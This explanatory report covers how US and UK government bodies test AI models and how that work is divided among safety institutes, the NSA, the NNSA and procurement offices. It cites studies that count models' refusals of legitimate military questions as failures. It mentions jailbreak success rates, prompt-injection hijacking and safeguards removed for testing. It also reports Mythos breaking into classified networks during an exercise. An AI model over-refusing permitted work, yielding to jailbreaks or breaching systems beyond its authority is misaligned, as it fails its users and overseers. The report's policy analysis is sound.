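# Who Tests AI Models for Governments: Civilian Institutes, Security Agencies and Procurement Offices

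## Two reasons a government tests an AI model, and who does it

Governments test AI models for two reasons. Safety evaluation examines what harm a model could do, or help someone do, regardless of who uses it. Evaluation for government use helps decide whether an agency should buy or use a model for a given task. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code and increasingly operate other software by themselves.

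Government testing took its present shape after November 2023, when the UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies responsible for the safety of advanced AI, without regulatory powers. Such an institute cannot forbid the release of a model it finds dangerous. Intelligence agencies, defence departments and the offices that buy software also test models or have a stake in the results. In the US, the division of this work changed repeatedly during 2026.

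### The parts of an evaluation

A tester first needs access to the model, then a set of tasks and a way to score the results. For the score to have consequences, somebody also has to set a threshold and make a decision. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes most of these parts. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was then the name of the US civilian testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. GLM-5.2 is a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company.

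CAISI could easily get access to GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had released it as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it up, and run it. CAISI ran it on its own cloud servers and didn't need permission. A company that keeps its weights private has to give testers access, and before release no one else can. CAISI got such access through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

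The tester then has to choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the usual ones: monitoring of use, classifiers (programs that screen what goes in and out), bans on users, and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Testers want the safeguards off when measuring the most a model can do, and on when measuring what a member of the public could get from it. CAISI tested the capabilities of two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model without their surrounding safeguards, although the models kept their refusal training, and used the configuration that the general public gets for its safeguard tests. NIST acknowledged that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this work.

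One set of tasks was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it, and must write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack. The score is the share of possible milestones the model reaches, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%.

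Such scores depend partly on the tester's set-up. CAISI found that its scores on mathematics tests ran 5 to 10% lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Tests are also simpler than real conditions. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two centres set another Chinese model, Kimi K3, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The centres concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if given a way in.

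A threshold is the score or finding at which something is supposed to happen. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models but didn't set a threshold. A government that wants to act on its tests needs one. In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to set one for cyber capabilities through a classified process, in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to determine which models pass it. The decision is what someone then does about the model, which may be to warn the developer, restrict access, buy the model or do nothing.

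### One result, two verdicts

In a hypothetical example, a tester sends a model 100 requests to attack a computer system. The model refuses 90 and carries out 10.

A safety tester counts the model's 90 refusals as successes and its 10 answers as failures. She reads the ten answers to see whether they would help an attacker, and asks the developer to make the model refuse those requests too. A military cyber unit whose operators have legal authority to break into an enemy's network may count the same 90 refusals as defects. Its commander will ask the developer for a version that refuses less, or look for another supplier. They agree on the count and neither is mistaken, but the tester is thinking of any member of the public who might type the request, while the commander is thinking of his own staff.

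Both ways of counting are used in practice. NIST evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that the most secure of them, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around safeguards). The American models tested for comparison answered 8%. NIST treated the 94% as a serious weakness.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) counted refusals as failures. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for military use and so has a commercial interest in finding ordinary models inadequate. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions of a kind that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might well refuse. The 31 public models tested refused between about 26% and 98% of them. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, 66.7%. The questions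 differed from NIST's, and the version of the model may have too, but it is striking that a DeepSeek R1 model did so badly on one test designed with government needs in mind and so well on another.

How often models refuse military work depends a good deal on who writes the questions. For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and removed violent content by hand. They too counted every refusal as a failure, but they saw few. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini answered about 94% of their questions correctly, but it refused about 95% of the veterans' questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues had picked because models were likely to refuse them.

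The two purposes do not always conflict. Neither kind of tester has reason to welcome a model's refusal to answer a question about how to protect civilians. Both want a model that resists hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for somebody else, such as an email. The purposes conflict when an ability is dangerous in most hands but wanted in a few. A safety tester would see a high score on ExploitBench as a sign of danger, while a cyber unit would see it as a reason to use the model. Under the June 2026 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, agencies are to assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations, so the same officials may have to weigh both the danger and the usefulness of a high score.

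A developer can ease the conflict by making two versions of a model, one for the public and one for a unit under tight control. The government must still settle who tests each version, and for whom. In October 2024, a national security memorandum from the Biden White House divided responsibility for testing. The US AI Safety Institute, as the civilian centre was then called, was to lead unclassified safety testing. Agencies considering AI systems for the government's own national security use, rather than the institute, remained responsible for judging them for that purpose. Every agency also remained free to test a model it was thinking of buying.

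### Three kinds of body

A standards body or safety institute specialises in measurement. Its staff build tests, run them on many companies' models and work out how far to trust the results. Officially, it aims to produce measurements that others will accept and to spot dangers early. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute. The American centre has had three names: the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name uses the term "super intelligence", which federal documents had begun to use for AI a month earlier.

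Safety is only part of CAISSI's work. As of November 2026, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed among the center's tasks both leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The center answers to the Secretary of Commerce through NIST, and to Congress for its funding. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

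Intelligence and defence agencies know what hostile states are trying to do and what their own side can do. The NSA, which is part of the US defence department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's national security systems. Its staff are better placed than a civilian laboratory to judge whether an exploit written by a model is new or would work on an important target. The agency wants to keep the ability to produce such exploits from adversaries, and has obvious uses for it too. It answers to the head of the defence department, the president, and committees of Congress that hear much of its evidence in closed sessions. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has the corresponding knowledge about nuclear weapons.

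A procurement office knows what job an agency needs done, market prices and what a contract must contain. It wants a product that does the job on terms it can defend to the agency head, auditors and losing bidders, who can challenge an award. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, need not do its own testing from scratch, because CAISI partnered with it to work out how to evaluate AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

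In practice, the bodies' work overlaps. NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek included a price comparison, which is mainly useful to buyers. Evaluators from across the US government may take part in the civilian centre's tests and give it feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce.

### Why some tests must be secret

Most of the tests described so far use questions that a tester could publish without much harm. A test of whether a model could help somebody design a nuclear weapon is different. A useful question has to concern a difficult step that the open literature does not settle, and its wording reveals which step that is. The tester also needs the correct answer in order to mark the model's, and that answer is secret. Even the mark is sensitive, because anyone who sees that an answer was marked correct, including the developer's engineers, learns that the model has hit on the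 real design. A cyber test has the same problem if it relies on a flaw that an intelligence agency has found and the software's maker has not fixed.

The solution is to test the model where the secrets are kept. In the 2024 memorandum, the White House asked the Energy Department to seek the capacity to test models with "restricted data", the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons, and to find secure ways to move companies' models into the facilities where it would test them. Agencies planning classified tests in biology and chemistry also had to consider how to prevent anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

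A test can also be private without being classified. CAISI keeps several of its own tests unpublished. One good reason is that a developer may train a model on published questions, deliberately or not, and the model's score then reflects memory more than skill. FitzGerald and colleagues withheld their military knowledge tests on national security grounds, though they let any member of the US military or civil servant request an audit. When a test is classified or just private, outsiders cannot check whether the questions were fair or the answer key was right, so they have to rely on somebody who can.

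### Five jobs, and who answers for them

The government's part in all this comes down to five jobs, and the useful question about any arrangement is who holds each one.

1. Getting access to the model, before its release if the test is to have any bearing on the release. American developers were still giving access voluntarily in November 2026.
2. Setting the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, or as good enough to use.
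3. Deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, and what happens next.
4. Publishing the results, or keeping them back. As a civilian agency CAISI could share its findings, and analysts doubted that this would continue if security agencies gained more control, according to the Hindustan Times in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
5. Buying the model for the government's own use.

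Accountability is a body's duty to explain its decisions to someone who can check them and impose consequences. A secret briefing to a congressional committee might meet that standard if the members can examine the tests and are willing to cut a budget or change a law, but a press release does not if nobody can see the evidence behind it. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, went further and told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety should be explained in public.

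One body can do several of these jobs and still be accountable for them. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the safety standards, but its mission doesn't depend on any particular car passing. An agency that wants to use an AI model does have a stake in the result, so it has a reason to set the threshold or interpret the score in whatever way gets it the model. If it also controls what the public learns about the test, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has done so.

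## The US AI Safety Institute and the interagency taskforce, 2023 to 2026

On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum that was the first to set out in writing how US agencies would divide the testing of AI models. President Trump cancelled it in June 2026. The division still matters because the civilian centre has kept much of the role Biden gave it, and because Biden left open some questions that became pressing in 2026.

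Biden had called for the memorandum a year earlier, in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which preceded the founding of the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum partly formalized work that was already under way when he signed it. The institute had made agreements with two developers in August 2024, and the Energy Department's nuclear experts had been testing an Anthropic model since April.

### Who was to test what

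Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25, made the AI Safety Institute developers' main contact in government for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The institute was to lead unclassified safety tests covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", meaning what a model might do without anyone directing it. Where appropriate, the tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. The Energy Department led the testing of models for nuclear weapons risks, even when the tests were unclassified.

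Other agencies were to add classified tests in the fields they knew best.

| Body | Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Commerce Department) | Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomy | Leads | Coordinates with the agencies that run them |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Offensive cyber operations | None assigned | Runs them |
| Energy Department, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Nuclear and radiological | Leads | Runs them |
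| Energy Department | Biological and chemical | None assigned | Sets up a pilot project with secure facilities |
| Department of Homeland Security | Biological and chemical | None assigned | Advises on which tests are feasible and what the results mean |

The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models (the most capable of their time) before release. It had to assess whether a model could aid a cyberattack, speed up work on a biological or chemical weapon, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the building of other models with the same abilities. It was to share its findings with the developer and the president's national security adviser. Once a year it also had to report to the president on its findings, on any fixes it had judged necessary and whether they worked, and on how good its methods were.

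The NSA had 120 days to develop a way to test models quickly and systematically in classified settings. Biden framed this as a safety task, directing the agency to measure how much a model, "if misused", could speed up offensive cyber operations.

The Energy Department was to act mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA needed facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, a set of automated tests that it would keep up to date, and a way for its experts to question a model themselves. Once it received a model at the right classification level, the department had 30 days to finish a first evaluation. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, further training that can bring out more of a model's capabilities. Like the institute, the department had to report to the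 president every year, and it had to recommend any corrections needed.

Homeland Security mostly advised, supplying expertise on chemical and biological threats, while its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) continued to apply the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure. No agency yet led classified tests in chemistry and biology, and Biden gave the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute 210 days to write a plan for them.

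Every agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to send the results to the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. Formally, this meant that a small civilian office would collect the government's knowledge of dangerous models. Biden's officials never had to meet a deadline for any of these tasks, because the earliest was February 21, 2025, a month after he left office.

Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The accompanying *Fact Sheet* (White House, 2026) called Biden's version outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. It directs the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to draw up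 standard methods for testing AI in national security. It isn't addressed to the Commerce Department and doesn't mention NIST or the civilian centre.

Nothing in the public text replaces Biden's list of safety tests, though Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may cover more. Earlier that month, Trump's Executive Order 14409 had given the NSA's director the decision on which models pass the cyber threshold. The centre's public mandate now rests mainly on a list of duties that the secretary of commerce, who heads its department, issued and that a later secretary could presumably change.

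### A taskforce with a civilian chair

A month after Biden signed his memorandum, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to help carry it out. The taskforce began on November 20, 2024, with the institute as its chair, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The other founding members were the Pentagon, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.

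The members were to share expertise and equipment, design new tests together and assess models jointly. Their joint work was to include red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find out how it fails. The taskforce's subjects went slightly beyond Biden's list of dangers to include critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

By May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies in the taskforce, but it didn't name the new ones. Some of the growth may reflect a different way of counting, or may be very recent, because in slides dated March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) still listed only the founding members. The institute, which had become CAISI, still chaired the taskforce, and NIST described CAISI as a "central hub" for testing across government.

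The arrangement is practical because CAISI can get models from their developers, and its partners have people who can recognize a dangerous answer. However, one of the taskforce's three stated goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". This blurs the distinction Biden made when he kept the institute out of judging models for the government's own national security use. If CAISI tells an agency that breaks into networks that a model is good at doing so, the agency may take the warning as a reason to use the model. Some national security missions are defensive, though, and agencies need to receive warnings to act on them.

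### How developers gave access

The institute first got a formal promise of access on August 29, 2024, when it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would let it examine major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so the institute could not have enforced them if a company had withheld a model.

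Both agreements stayed in place after the change of president, but CAISI renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as the government technology outlet MeriTalk reported.

NIST said in March 2026 that its memoranda with developers typically give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. Under these agreements, CAISI shares its results in confidence to help improve safeguards and test methods. The developer also waives its terms of service, which might otherwise forbid CAISI from jailbreaking the model and probing it for security problems. The confidentiality gives developers a good reason to cooperate, but it also means the public may never learn how a model performed.

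On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with publicly announced agreements to five. The new agreements cover research and the evaluation of models before and after release. NIST added that they support testing in classified environments, which it had not mentioned when it announced the 2024 agreements. Evaluators from several agencies could therefore examine a model on classified systems, with its safeguards reduced or removed.

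NIST announced its total of more than 40 completed evaluations on the same day. It gave no breakdown by developer or type of risk and didn't say whether any company had changed or delayed a model because of CAISI's findings, so the total doesn't show whether the evaluations made anyone safer.

CAISI also makes agreements with organisations that build tests, including the research groups METR and RAND and the company Scale AI. The agreements can give it access to private benchmarks (sets of test questions). The partnership with Scale produced its first published benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry.

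### The new name and mission of June 2025

Howard Lutnick, Trump's secretary of commerce, announced on June 3, 2025 that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and said innovators would no longer be limited by such standards.

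Less changed in practice than the language suggests. CAISI remained industry's main contact in government. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also write guidelines, as the institute had, although these would now be about security.

Lutnick's larger changes were to the centre's remit. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department left out discrimination, privacy and models acting on their own, the last of which Biden had named as a danger. CAISI's new tasks included comparing American systems with those of adversaries, tracking the adoption of foreign AI, and looking for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' models. By March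 2026, NIST's slides listed the spread of AI through the American economy as the centre's first area of focus and support for the adoption of American AI abroad as its second. Both are reasonable aims for a commerce department, but the second gives the centre a reason to want American models to do well in its tests.

Biden's memorandum stayed formally in force for another year, so the centre had a list of duties from each administration, and only Biden's covered civil rights.

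Lutnick, like Biden, limited the centre's lead role to "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. NIST still used those words in November 2026, after the centre had become CAISSI. The limit doesn't bar the centre's staff from classified work. Lutnick also told CAISI to develop and conduct evaluations with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, and the agreements of May 2026 allow for classified tests.

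The centre leads on testing for cyber or biological risk until a test requires classified information. Another agency then presumably takes over, and gains much of the control over what anyone may say about the test afterwards. This may well be the stage at which the test becomes most informative.

### Nuclear tests with Anthropic

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a subject a civilian centre cannot handle alone, because the correct answers are secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA experts tried to get the models to reveal information that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model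 had been tested in a top secret environment. It did not disclose the findings.

After a year of this testing, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier together to pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the work in some detail:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment and learned what dangerous conversations looked like.
2. They wrote a list of signs that separate a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic.
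3. Anthropic's staff used the list to build the classifier.
4. They generated test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made improvements, and they repeated the cycle.

The test prompts had to be artificial because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

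In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and labelled the other 5.2% as harmless (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). It raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct.

The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but this is weak evidence that it would raise few in real use. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed, which made up 3.8% of all the prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4%. Hardly any real conversations are about building nuclear weapons, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms could far outnumber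 the real cases.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that only discussed events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Encouragingly, the classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running, but Anthropic published no error rates for real use.

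The published numbers, however, cover only the classifier. Anthropic has not said publicly whether Claude could have helped anyone work towards a weapon, or whether the newer model was more dangerous than the older one. The company under test is also the main public source for the results, and it decided how widely to use the classifier. The agency drew on secret knowledge to write a list that a civilian centre could not have written, and the project shows that a company can act on such a list without learning the secrets.

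A dispute over how the government may use Claude then put at risk the partnership's nuclear tests, which examine whether the model endangers the public. In early 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports an NNSA spokesperson's statement that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The statement left open whether the nuclear tests would continue.

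NSPM-11 seems to allow for the difficulty. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against Trump's AI policies, but lets agency heads make exceptions of up to a year. The White House listed "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible grounds for an exception.

### Disagreements and joint findings

Suppose in 2025 the institute's unclassified tests had suggested that a new model would help hackers only a little, but the NSA, testing with software flaws that only it knew about, had found that the model helped them a great deal. Under Biden's memorandum, the NSA would have sent its results to the institute within 30 days. Either body could have determined that the model might significantly harm public safety, and the institute would then have told the developer. Biden did not say what should happen if the institute disagreed with the warning it had to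 deliver. He also did not define significant harm, so the two bodies could have agreed on every score and still disagreed about whether to send a warning.

The national security adviser was the natural choice to settle disagreements between the institute and the Energy Department, because both sent their annual reports to the president through the adviser. But the White House gave the adviser no power to do so. The National Security Agency didn't have to report annually on its model tests, so the president might have read about its findings in a summary written by the institute. The taskforce doesn't provide a way to settle disagreements either. NIST's announcement and slides name a chair but include no voting rule or appeal process.

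Neither body could have stopped the model's release, which limits how much this matters. But a developer that gets two different answers from the government can choose the more convenient one, and an approaching release date gives it a strong reason to do so.

Biden also did not specify who could publish findings that several agencies had reached together, though he arranged for results to be shared within the government and with the developer. Everyone involved may have a reason to object to publication. The NSA has secrets to protect, the developer has been promised confidentiality, and the centre needs the developer's goodwill to get the next model. Two civilian centres can agree on publication between themselves, as CAISI and UK AISI did for their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Agreement is harder when one partner has used classified information, because that partner can block publication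 by citing secrets that the others may not be able to assess.

Trump's replacement covers the publication of test methods but not of findings, and the president's science adviser and the national cyber director must review the methods first. By then the centre's freedom to publish even its own work was in doubt. In a letter of June 26, 2026, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together, with CAISI's research published "to the extent possible".

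## Executive Order 14409: the NSA decides which models are covered

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the head of the NSA the job of deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking for the government to want to examine them early. The order concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Developers take part voluntarily. As of early November 2026, the White House had not published the test or the rules for developers who volunteer.

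### Mythos and the cancelled signing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was probably the model that most worried officials in the spring of 2026. It had beaten GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 at writing browser exploits, and Anthropic had restricted it to selected users. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the order seemed to respond to the cyber risks of the most advanced models.

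Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. A US official then told an editor at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise to test the security of internal networks, as Defense One (2026) reported. The two accounts are compatible, and an exercise in which the testers got into most of the classified systems would still be alarming. How alarming depends heavily on how much access they gave Mythos at the start, which neither account covers.

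People were already arguing in May about who should see such models first. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, saw no need for a new system because CAISI was already testing models before release and developers could agree to give it their most novel ones a few weeks early. It predicted that any choke point would become a political tool.

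Trump called off a first signing in May because, he said, he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials had considered a 90-day review period. Under the order Trump signed in June, the government asks for up to 30 days, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

### Who builds the test and who decides

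Section 3 of the order gave the largest roles to the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Pentagon) and the cybersecurity agency CISA (acting for Homeland Security). It gave them 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

| Official | Building the benchmark and framework | Determining what counts as covered |
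|---|---|---|
| Secretary of the Treasury | Responsible | Not named |
| Director of the NSA | Responsible | Decides |
| Director of CISA | Responsible | Consulted |
| National cyber director | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Director of NIST, for the Commerce Department | Consulted | Not named |
| Other Pentagon representatives | Not named | Consulted as appropriate |

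NIST's director advises on how to build the benchmark, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST's director on the most important decision, which is what counts as a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model that passes the threshold. The order doesn't mention CAISI, even though CAISI has experience testing unreleased models. The NSA can ask CAISI for help, and the two already work together in the TRAINS Taskforce, but it doesn't have to.

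The sentence that gives the NSA's director the decision is loosely drafted. It begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" and follows an instruction to determine the threshold for covered models and to share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. Taken literally, it means that the director sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, took it to mean that the director also makes the final decision on each model, which fits the order's purpose better. Senator Budd's office read the director's power as covering the sharing of assessments. The difference may not matter much in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold will have much influence over the rest, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to argue that the wrong official had made a decision.

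The public knows very little about the benchmark. A developer may learn its model's score but has no right to it, and Hickok pointed out that employees without a security clearance may not learn the score even if they helped build the model. Trump provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as an open question which organisations would do the technical work of developing the benchmark.

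### The ban on reading the order as a licensing scheme

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing an AI model. An NSA official therefore can't cite section 3 to make a company wait for permission, and a company that releases a model without asking has not broken the order.

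Trump gave up little by including the disclaimer. Just Security argued that he couldn't lawfully have created a licensing scheme by order anyway, because he would have needed a statute authorizing it and the order doesn't invoke one. The disclaimer also doesn't limit agencies' powers under other laws, which Trump expressly preserved elsewhere in the order. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls, which don't depend on section 3, to make Anthropic suspend two models.

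The order also includes a clause, standard in executive orders, saying that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer therefore could not sue under the order to hold the government to 30 days.

### One model's path

This timetable follows an imaginary model, Heron, whose developer cooperates fully. The framework's terms are secret, so the timetable is based on the text of the order, and its dates are invented.

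- **January 4, 2027.** Heron is still in development. Its developer asks the government whether it will count as a covered frontier model, and lets officials run the classified benchmark on it.
- **January 25.** The NSA's director consults the other officials and determines that Heron is covered.
- **February 1.** The developer gives the government access, on terms that protect its secrets and intellectual property. Over the next few weeks the two sides choose trusted partners, the organisations that will get Heron early. They might pick a power company, a bank and a maker of widely used software.
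- **March 3.** The partners get Heron and start using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.
- **April 14.** The developer releases Heron to the public.

The 30-day window runs from February 1 to March 3. It ends with release to "other trusted partners", which implies that the government counts itself as one. Press accounts often say it ends with public release instead. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, described it that way, and CBS News and Semafor wrote only of 30 days before release. If they were right, Heron would be on sale on March 3, and the partners would have to make their repairs during the government's 30 days. Under the actual text, the public waits 72 days from the start of government access, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public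 does.

It sets no limit on the earlier stage either. The three weeks in January don't count towards the 30 days, because Heron is not yet a covered model.

The order gives the NSA no way to demand the model if the developer never makes contact. If the developer thinks the director is wrong about Heron, it cannot appeal. If the testers discover on February 27 that Heron can break into power stations, they can ask for more time, but the developer can refuse.

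*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) discusses this problem in the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to approved partners for about two weeks that summer after talks with the administration. It was unclear when the countdown had started, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when time ran out. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wanted the model to be released by default when time ran out, unless the government named the law that allowed it to hold the model back for longer.

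### The framework, complete but unpublished

On August 3, 2026, a White House official told reporters that the administration had completed the framework on time. The official wouldn't describe its contents. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework, quotes the official's explanation, as reported by Axios: "Just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

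The next day officials discussed the framework in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. They told the companies that they would not publish it but planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). People in the industry worried that companies that had not attended would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Forlini called the document under discussion a "current draft", so it may not have been as complete as the official had claimed.

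It was also unclear which developers the administration had in mind. Politico's sources said the reviews would cover only the top American models, as Semafor noted, while The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models. Early review could be especially useful for open models because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. But the Chinese companies whose open models CAISI has tested after release have little reason to volunteer. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown to outsiders, along with whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

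OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and called the process "productive". He also talked about working with safety institutes in the US and Britain, so it's hard to tell how much of his praise was for the NSA's review. CBS News reported that neither the government nor a developer has to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place. Developers can therefore choose to publicize only the reviews that went well.

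The order asks developers for early access only to covered models, but the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). One legitimate reason to want the rest is that the NSA can't know whether a model passes the threshold until it has tested it.

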